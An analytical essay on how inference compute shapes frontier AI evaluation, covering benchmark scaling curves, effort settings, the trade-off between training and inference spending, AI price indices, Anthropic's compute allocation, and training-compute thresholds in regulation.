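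McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured curves of this kind for AISI. Their main experiment used three generations each of Claude Opus and GPT-5, released between May 2025 and March 2026. Every model used the same software and had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. When the text grew too long, the model replaced earlier parts with a summary. It could also submit several answers, and in one of two conditions it was told whether each was correct. McFadyen and colleagues also used earlier AISI results from ten models on hacking puzzles, with budgets of 50 million tokens.

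The table shows how the curves changed with release date. A value of +1 means later models always had the higher figure, and −1 means they always had the lower one. Six models make 15 pairs, so +0.60 means the later model had the higher figure in 12 of them.

| Benchmark | Score at the largest budget | Tokens needed before it starts to succeed | Gain per tenfold increase in tokens after that |
|---|---|---|---|
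| Hacking puzzles | +0.94 | −0.36 | +0.94 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | +0.87 | −0.47 | +0.60 |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | +0.87 | −0.33 | +0.60 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | +0.73 | −0.47 | +0.07 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software issues) | +0.41 | −0.33 | +0.20 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | +0.07 | −0.47 | −0.07 |

Newer models scored higher with the same maximum budget on every benchmark except HealthBench, where the difference was negligible. They also gained more from additional tokens on the hacking puzzles, TerminalBench and FrontierMath, but showed little sign of this on the other three. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, likewise finds that the curves have moved upward and the largest useful budget has grown, while the gain per token shows no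 consistent trend. It also estimates that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 takes about 25 times more inference compute, which is close to the rates from before reasoning models.

Newer models also benefited from larger token budgets on some tasks. On FrontierMath, most later models kept improving with more tokens beyond the point where Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points on average. On HealthBench, however, all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens.

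McFadyen and colleagues then separated the gains into solving new tasks, solving them more reliably, and using fewer tokens. Using a fitted statistical model, they estimate that the newest AI model was 63 percentage points more likely than the oldest to solve a FrontierMath problem of average difficulty at least twice in repeated attempts. For a hacking puzzle of average difficulty, the difference was 49 points. When models could solve a task, the newest needed only about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest on the hacking puzzles and two-thirds as many on TerminalBench. Token use did not clearly change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

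This is strong evidence that progress from mid-2025 to early 2026 did not come mostly from writing longer answers to the same questions. On tasks within reach, newer models wrote about as much as older ones, or less. They used large token budgets to solve harder tasks, but the older models had the same budgets and often couldn't make use of them. On FrontierMath without feedback, 94% of attempts ended because the model kept repeating its answer, and 6% because it ran out of tokens.

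The same number of tokens doesn't necessarily take the same amount of compute, since the newer models may have more active parameters and the companies don't publish model sizes. The FrontierMath results also rest on 12 public problems, some of which may have been in the newer models' training data. The curves count an attempt as successful if any of its submissions was right, even when the model couldn't identify which one.

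### Effort settings and repeated attempts

*GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, gives results for one model at five effort settings. The company's Intelligence Index combines nine evaluations. The last column below shows the approximate number of tokens per task, which is the time per task multiplied by the model's output speed.

| Effort setting | Index score | Minutes per task | Output tokens per task |
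|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 3.6 | 9,000 |
| Medium | 52 | 6.9 | 18,000 |
| High | 55 | 9.8 | 23,000 |
| Extra high | 55 | 11.6 | 27,000 |
| Max | 57 | 22.2 | 52,000 |

Longer reasoning clearly contributes to Astra's best score, but most of the gain comes from raising effort from low to medium, which doubles the tokens and adds 9 points. Going from medium to max nearly triples the tokens and adds only 5 points. The average cost per task rises from $1.42 at low effort to $6.24 at max.

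This affects comparisons between models because companies tend to publish their best results. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports the model's highest score across effort settings. A higher headline score can therefore come from a better model or from a setting that allows more reasoning.

On a few tests, OpenAI gives enough detail to tell them apart. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests models on computer tasks, Astra scored 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes. Astra was therefore better without taking longer, although time is only a rough measure of compute. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out how software operates without its source code, OpenAI reports results for repeated attempts:

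| Model | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | Gain in points | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% | 12.8 | by a factor of 1.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% | 11.2 | by a factor of 15 |

Sol did much worse with four attempts than Astra did with one. Which model gained more from the extra attempts again depends on how the gain is measured, because Astra gained slightly fewer percentage points but eliminated a far larger share of its failures.

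Epoch's index also scores OpenAI's Pro versions, which use more inference compute per question. GPT-5 Pro scored only 0.3 points above GPT-5. The difference grew to 1.8 points for GPT-5.2, 2.1 for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for GPT-5.5. That suggests newer models benefit more from additional compute, but each difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. The Pro versions also don't explain the index's steep slope, because the record rose by 13.4 points a year from o1 to Claude Fable 5, neither of which is a Pro version.

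AISI's *More compute, more capability* points out that limits on inference can also distort the apparent rate of progress. In OpenAI's tests on a set of recent software vulnerabilities, for example, Sol succeeded on 5.5% with a limit of 300 turns, compared with 39.0% for Astra, an apparent sevenfold improvement. OpenAI notes that Sol reached 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits, which reduces Astra's advantage to about 3.4-fold.

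### Reasoning beyond the lengths used in training

If models can use longer reasoning only after training on equally long attempts, more inference compute requires more training compute. If each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million training answers had been a million tokens long, the total would have been 5.3 trillion tokens, over a third of the number used to pretrain its base model. A model that keeps improving as it reasons for much longer than it did in training avoids much of this extra training compute.

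Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, calls such improvement compute extrapolation. To measure it, he defines a training limit N such that 99% of training compute went to tasks that used no more than N each, so a few unusually long tasks don't change the limit much. A model shows compute extrapolation if its performance keeps rising when it uses the same method with, say, 10 or 1,000 times N on a task.

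He describes the improvement with two numbers. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope p compares the gain beyond N with the gain we would expect by extending the earlier curve:

performance at compute C = f(N) + p · [f(C) − f(N)]

Here f is the curve fitted to results below N. Suppose a model gains 10 points from every tenfold increase in compute up to N. Extending that curve to 100 times N predicts another 20 points. If the model actually gains 10, then p is 0.5.

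According to Tillman, there is good evidence that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 could not go much beyond their training limits, and that companies began to master compute extrapolation only in the year before his November 2026 essay. He thinks they may have done so only in some fields, most likely mathematics and cybersecurity, because a model can more easily check its progress there. R1-Zero's accuracy and answer length jumped when DeepSeek raised the maximum length, which fits his account of early models. But raising the limit also changed the training, so the jump doesn't show how the earlier version would have performed with longer answers.

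AISI and the security company Irregular found that, since November 2025, frontier models have made productive use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than typical cybersecurity evaluations allow. This fits Tillman's timing, but it compares the models' token use with evaluation limits, not with their training. Outsiders don't know N for any of these models. If a developer trained a model on attempts of 50 million tokens, its success at that length would come from expensive reinforcement learning rather than extrapolation.

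Some results from McFadyen and colleagues also complicate the dates. All ten models they tested on hacking puzzles were still improving at 50 million tokens, including OpenAI's o3 from April 2025. The researchers counted any gain of more than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens as improvement, so o3 may have gained very little. The model could also summarise its earlier work and try again after a wrong answer, which can add successes even if it never learned to use a longer chain of thought.

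Tillman's slope has its own weakness when performance is a success rate, because p falls as the rate approaches 100%, even if the model uses additional compute as well as before. Comparing reductions in the failure rate would partly avoid this.

Software around the model may also help it handle longer tasks without longer training. OpenAI has added an experimental feature that lets Astra keep notes and search its earlier work when a programming task involves more text than it can process at once. Earlier models relied on repeated summaries, which could leave out why a previous fix had failed. If the notes let Astra work productively for longer, some of the gain on long tasks will come from better memory rather than a larger training run.

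## Paying once for training or each time for reasoning

A developer trains a model once, and all its users share the cost. A long chain of thought takes compute again for every question. If more training and longer reasoning would improve the answers equally, which is cheaper depends on how much people will use the model. This difference between one-time and recurring costs is also behind a dispute over whether reasoning models will stay expensive.

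### When inference overtakes pretraining

By the estimates of 6ND and 2N, inference has used as much compute as pretraining after 3D tokens. Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens. Pretraining takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP and each token of an answer takes 2 × 10^11, so the break-even comes at 30 trillion tokens. That is 30 billion answers of 1,000 tokens, or 3 billion answers of 10,000 tokens if the model reasons at length. For the longer answers, the compute divides as follows:

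| Answers over the model's lifetime | Pretraining FLOP per answer | Inference FLOP per answer | Pretraining share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 2 × 10^17 | 2 × 10^15 | 99% |
| 300 million | 2 × 10^16 | 2 × 10^15 | 91% |
| 3 billion | 2 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^15 | 50% |
| 30 billion | 2 × 10^14 | 2 × 10^15 | 9% |

Popular services pass the break-even point quickly. In 2024, Sam Altman said that OpenAI generated about 100 billion tokens a day. At that rate, it would take 300 days to reach 30 trillion. By May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Google claimed to serve 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products, a rate that would reach 30 trillion in about seven hours. Google divides this traffic among many models, most of them probably smaller than the one in the example, so the comparison only gives a sense of scale.

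The estimate of 3D leaves out several costs. Reinforcement learning and experiments add to the developer's costs before release, which moves the break-even point later. Chips are less efficient at generating text than at pretraining, which moves it earlier if we count dollars instead of FLOP. The model also has to process each user's prompt and attend to all the earlier text as it generates more.

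Long prompts can greatly reduce how much text the same chips can generate. Epoch AI estimated how fast all the Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could run Kimi K2.6, an open model. With prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, they could generate about 20 billion tokens a second. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, which are typical of some programming agents, they could generate only 500 million, a fortieth as many. The extra prompt tokens account for a factor of 14. Most of the remaining factor of about 3 probably comes from attention to the earlier text and from moving data in and out of memory, which the 2N estimate ignores.

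Developers also replace their models every few months, so they pay for training again with each new model. If the model in the example stays on the market for two months, it has to answer 50 million questions a day to reach the break-even point.

Toby Ord's essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers what happens to the industry if developers put the next hundredfold increase in compute into longer answers. Language models have so far resembled software, which costs a lot to develop and little to supply to one more customer. That favours a few large companies with low prices. If each answer takes 100 times the compute, each extra customer becomes expensive to serve, and smaller companies may have more room to compete. A company's chips could also handle only 1% as many tasks at once with a new model. However, users can reserve the extra compute for questions that need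 it. Ord imagines using 1,000 times the usual amount on a deep mathematics problem, for example.

### The case for spending equally on both

Altman's figure led Ege Erdil to ask why OpenAI's training and inference costs were so close. At the time, developers trained models on about 10 trillion tokens. Each training token costs as much as three inference tokens, so training cost about as much as generating 30 trillion tokens, and OpenAI was generating about 36 trillion a year. In Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, Erdil argued that the costs were close because a developer who can trade one kind of compute for the other minimizes total costs by spending comparable amounts on both.

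Suppose ten times as much training compute lets a company cut inference compute tenfold at the same performance. If it uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference, it could then switch to 10 of each, which would reduce the total from 101 to 20.

More generally, suppose that raising training compute by β factors of ten allows a cut in inference compute of α factors of ten. Write T for training compute and I for inference compute over all questions. The total is then lowest when a small trade in either direction saves nothing, which requires

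αI = βT

Training should therefore get a share of α / (α + β). Applied to exchange rates from earlier sections, and to the figures for overtraining that Erdil reproduces, the formula gives:

| Exchange rate | Factor in training | Factor in inference | Best share for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining a smaller model | 16 | 5 | 37% |
| Jones, search in Hex | 10 | 15 | 54% |
| MIRI, recent language models | 10 | 25 | 58% |
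| Villalobos and Atkinson, most language tasks | 10 | 10 to 100 | 50 to 67% |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, cheap checking | 1,000 | 1 million | 67% |

The exchange rates between training and inference compute differ widely, but the best share for training stays between about a third and two thirds. Using ten times as much compute for training as for inference would be best only if a tenfold increase in training compute cut the inference compute needed by a factor of ten billion. Erdil's result therefore doesn't depend on knowing the exchange rate precisely.

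The formula also implies that growing demand is a reason to train more and to reason less about each question, as in overtraining. If the exchange rate is one to one and a company gets 100 times as many questions, it minimizes total compute at the same performance by using ten times the training compute and a tenth of the inference compute per question. Total inference compute then also rises tenfold and still equals training compute.

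Some of the simplifications matter little. If a FLOP costs more in inference than in training, the company should, by the same argument, equalise spending between the two rather than FLOP. The argument also applies to a company that has a fixed budget and wants the best performance, since any money saved without losing performance could be spent on improving it.

The argument holds only if the company can trade training compute for inference compute near its current levels of both. More inference can't replace training if a model never solves a kind of problem or never learned a fact. Erdil worries most about the opposite case, in which developers have used every known way to save inference through training and inference still accounts for most of the cost. Nothing would then bring the two back into balance. He also assumes that developers can predict demand, and he ignores that compute gets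 cheaper over time, which favours inference because it comes later.

### Whether long answers stay expensive

Ord expects the shift to reasoning to impose a lasting cost. He thinks reinforcement learning gives poor returns and helps largely by making longer outputs useful, so he expects further gains to come mainly from inference, which must be paid for with each use. Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that such costs can be significant at first but may not last, because the price of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly.

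Developers lower that price by distilling large models into small ones, finding ways to generate each token with less work, and training models to reason more concisely. New chips also do more computation per dollar. On FrontierMath, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to reach 27% accuracy. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million. The cost fell only about threefold, equivalent to about fivefold a year, which implies that the price per token roughly tripled.

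Epoch AI estimated very roughly that the price of a given AI capability generally falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a job that cost $50,000 with the first AI able to do it would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Epoch concedes that the trend may slow, since very small models may never become good agents. It adds that benchmarks tend to overstate the abilities of distilled models, which can be brittle in other uses.

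Ord and Epoch are partly describing different customers. Someone who wants the same work done next year will pay much less. Someone who always wants the best available results will move on to harder tasks, and if those take ten times as much inference while the price of inference falls tenfold, the bill stays the same. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), at MIT's FutureTech group, present evidence for both positions in *The Price of Progress*. They found that the price of a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, but also that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had required more expensive models. They attribute the fall in price to economic forces such as competition, better hardware and better algorithms.

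Epoch's reply also depends on continued training. Distillation needs a strong teacher model, and a developer who trains a small model for longer to make it more capable pays once to save on every answer. The cost of reasoning falls partly because companies learn what longer reasoning can achieve and then substitute training for inference.

Ord's claim also has to account for the growing size of the tasks. Redwood Research found that on tasks a frontier model completes half the time, the model costs roughly 3% as much as a human, and that this share did not rise as models improved. The figure covers only successful attempts. If failures cost as much as successes, the true share would be about 6%, which is still small. This is better evidence than the invented numbers in Redwood Research's earlier post, though an average can hide tasks that need a lot of expensive inference.

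Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that total spending on compute keeps climbing even as its unit cost plummets, because usage is growing faster. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them grew 3.4-fold. The demand figure is uncertain because it counts tokens from models of unknown size. If it is roughly right, a shortage could keep the best models expensive even as older capabilities get cheaper.

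### What the price indices measure

In September 2026, Epoch AI published the more rigorous estimate it had promised, and reported that the price of reaching a given level of performance was falling 13-fold a year. The estimate tracks the cheapest way to reach each level across models, effort settings and token budgets, so it accounts for the length of answers, which older estimates based on price per token left out.

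A broader index from the Oxford Internet Institute shows a much slower fall. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 21,024 list prices with a capability scale estimated from benchmark scores. He then calculated how the price of a token changed between January 2025 and July 2026 for models of equal capability:

| Estimate | What it follows | Fall in price per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Cheapest way to reach a given performance, per task | 13-fold |
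| Gundlach and colleagues | Given benchmark score | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu, adjusted for capability | Models on sale, per token | 1.7-fold (95% interval 1.1 to 2.4) |
| Zhu, not adjusted | The same model over time, per token | 1.07-fold |

Companies rarely cut the price of an existing model by much. Instead they release a more capable one at a similar price, so a customer who keeps the same model saves almost nothing. Half of the fall in Zhu's index came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini entered the data. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026.

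Zhu's estimate is sensitive to his method. It gives every model's price equal weight, regardless of how many people use the model. In a check on 56 models in 2025, weighting them by token use raised the annual price fall from about 7-fold to about 22-fold. Removing six benchmarks that may have leaked into training data reduced the fall for the whole market to about 1.4-fold. Zhu and Epoch can both be right because Epoch describes what a customer can save by always switching to the cheapest adequate option, while Zhu describes list prices across the market.

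For reasoning models, the price per completed task matters more than the price per token. If the token price falls by 40% but answers become three times as long, each answer costs 80% more. An earlier version of Zhu's paper reported a per-task result, but the November 2026 version withdraws it. In the main estimate, the price per task could have fallen by 77% a year or risen by 86%.

This uncertainty reflects weak data and isn't evidence that tasks stopped getting cheaper. Zhu had to apply a single mid-2026 measurement of each model's tokens per task to earlier months as well. His per-task prices also cover only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch's estimate. So Epoch's claim about the price per task is still the best available, but nobody has confirmed it with an independent index.

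### How companies divide their compute

Anthropic's prospectus, which the company published in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, gives the clearest view of how a frontier developer divides its spending. The figures below come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and the last two rows are the outlet's estimates:

| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Increase |
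|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | 14-fold |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8-fold |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3-fold |
| Free access, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | 5.4-fold |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9-fold |

Spending on training and research and spending on serving have both risen, but the first grew about twice as fast. In early 2025 the two were nearly equal, as we would expect from Erdil's argument. A year later, Anthropic was spending 2.5 times as much on training, research and internal use as on serving paying customers. If that were the best split, ten times more training would have to cut the inference needed by a factor of about 300, which is more than most of the measured exchange rates suggest.

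This comparison is uncertain because research spending in one half-year pays for models that earn money later, and Anthropic is growing very fast. Its serving costs in early 2026 were twice its research costs a year earlier. The right lag between the two is probably less than a year, which would make the two costs closer to equal.

The category of training and research is also broader than the training runs in Erdil's argument. It includes experiments and the company's own use of Claude, which is inference. The same is probably true at OpenAI, where researchers' use of coding agents has recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The research share in a company's accounts can therefore grow while more of its chips run finished models.

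Serving costs were also low partly because Anthropic didn't have enough chips. It says customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. It could have served more customers by doing less research, but it kept about two thirds of its compute for training, research and internal use. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that inference is replacing training as the main use of a frontier company's compute.

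Total spending has continued to climb. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole first half of the year. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These totals don't separate training from inference. OpenAI's filing is confidential, so outsiders have only older estimates of how its spending divides between the two, such as the 44% for inference that Transformer cited.

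In early 2026, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve its customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Long answers evidently don't hurt its profits, because customers pay far more than the answers cost to produce. Tom's Hardware also reports the company's claim that Opus 5.5 cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through a lower price and greater efficiency. Customers still pay for every use, as Ord argues, but they were willing to spend 14 times as much as a year before.

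### Rules based on training compute

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need oversight. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord argues that inference-time scaling could make this approach unreliable, because a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times the usual inference compute. Someone could afford this for a few important tasks even if it were too expensive for general use. The strongest objection, which Ord concedes, is that many methods stop improving long before such a large increase, and getting past that point takes further research. AISI's tests support this, since older models often couldn't make use of the token budgets that helped newer ones. But the objection is weaker for smaller jumps near the threshold. By MIRI's exchange rate, a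 model trained with 10^24 FLOP needs only about 25 times more inference to match one trained with 10^25. Ord suggests adding a lower threshold for models with post-training that lets them benefit from heavy inference, though he admits this would make the rules more complex and the boundary less clear.
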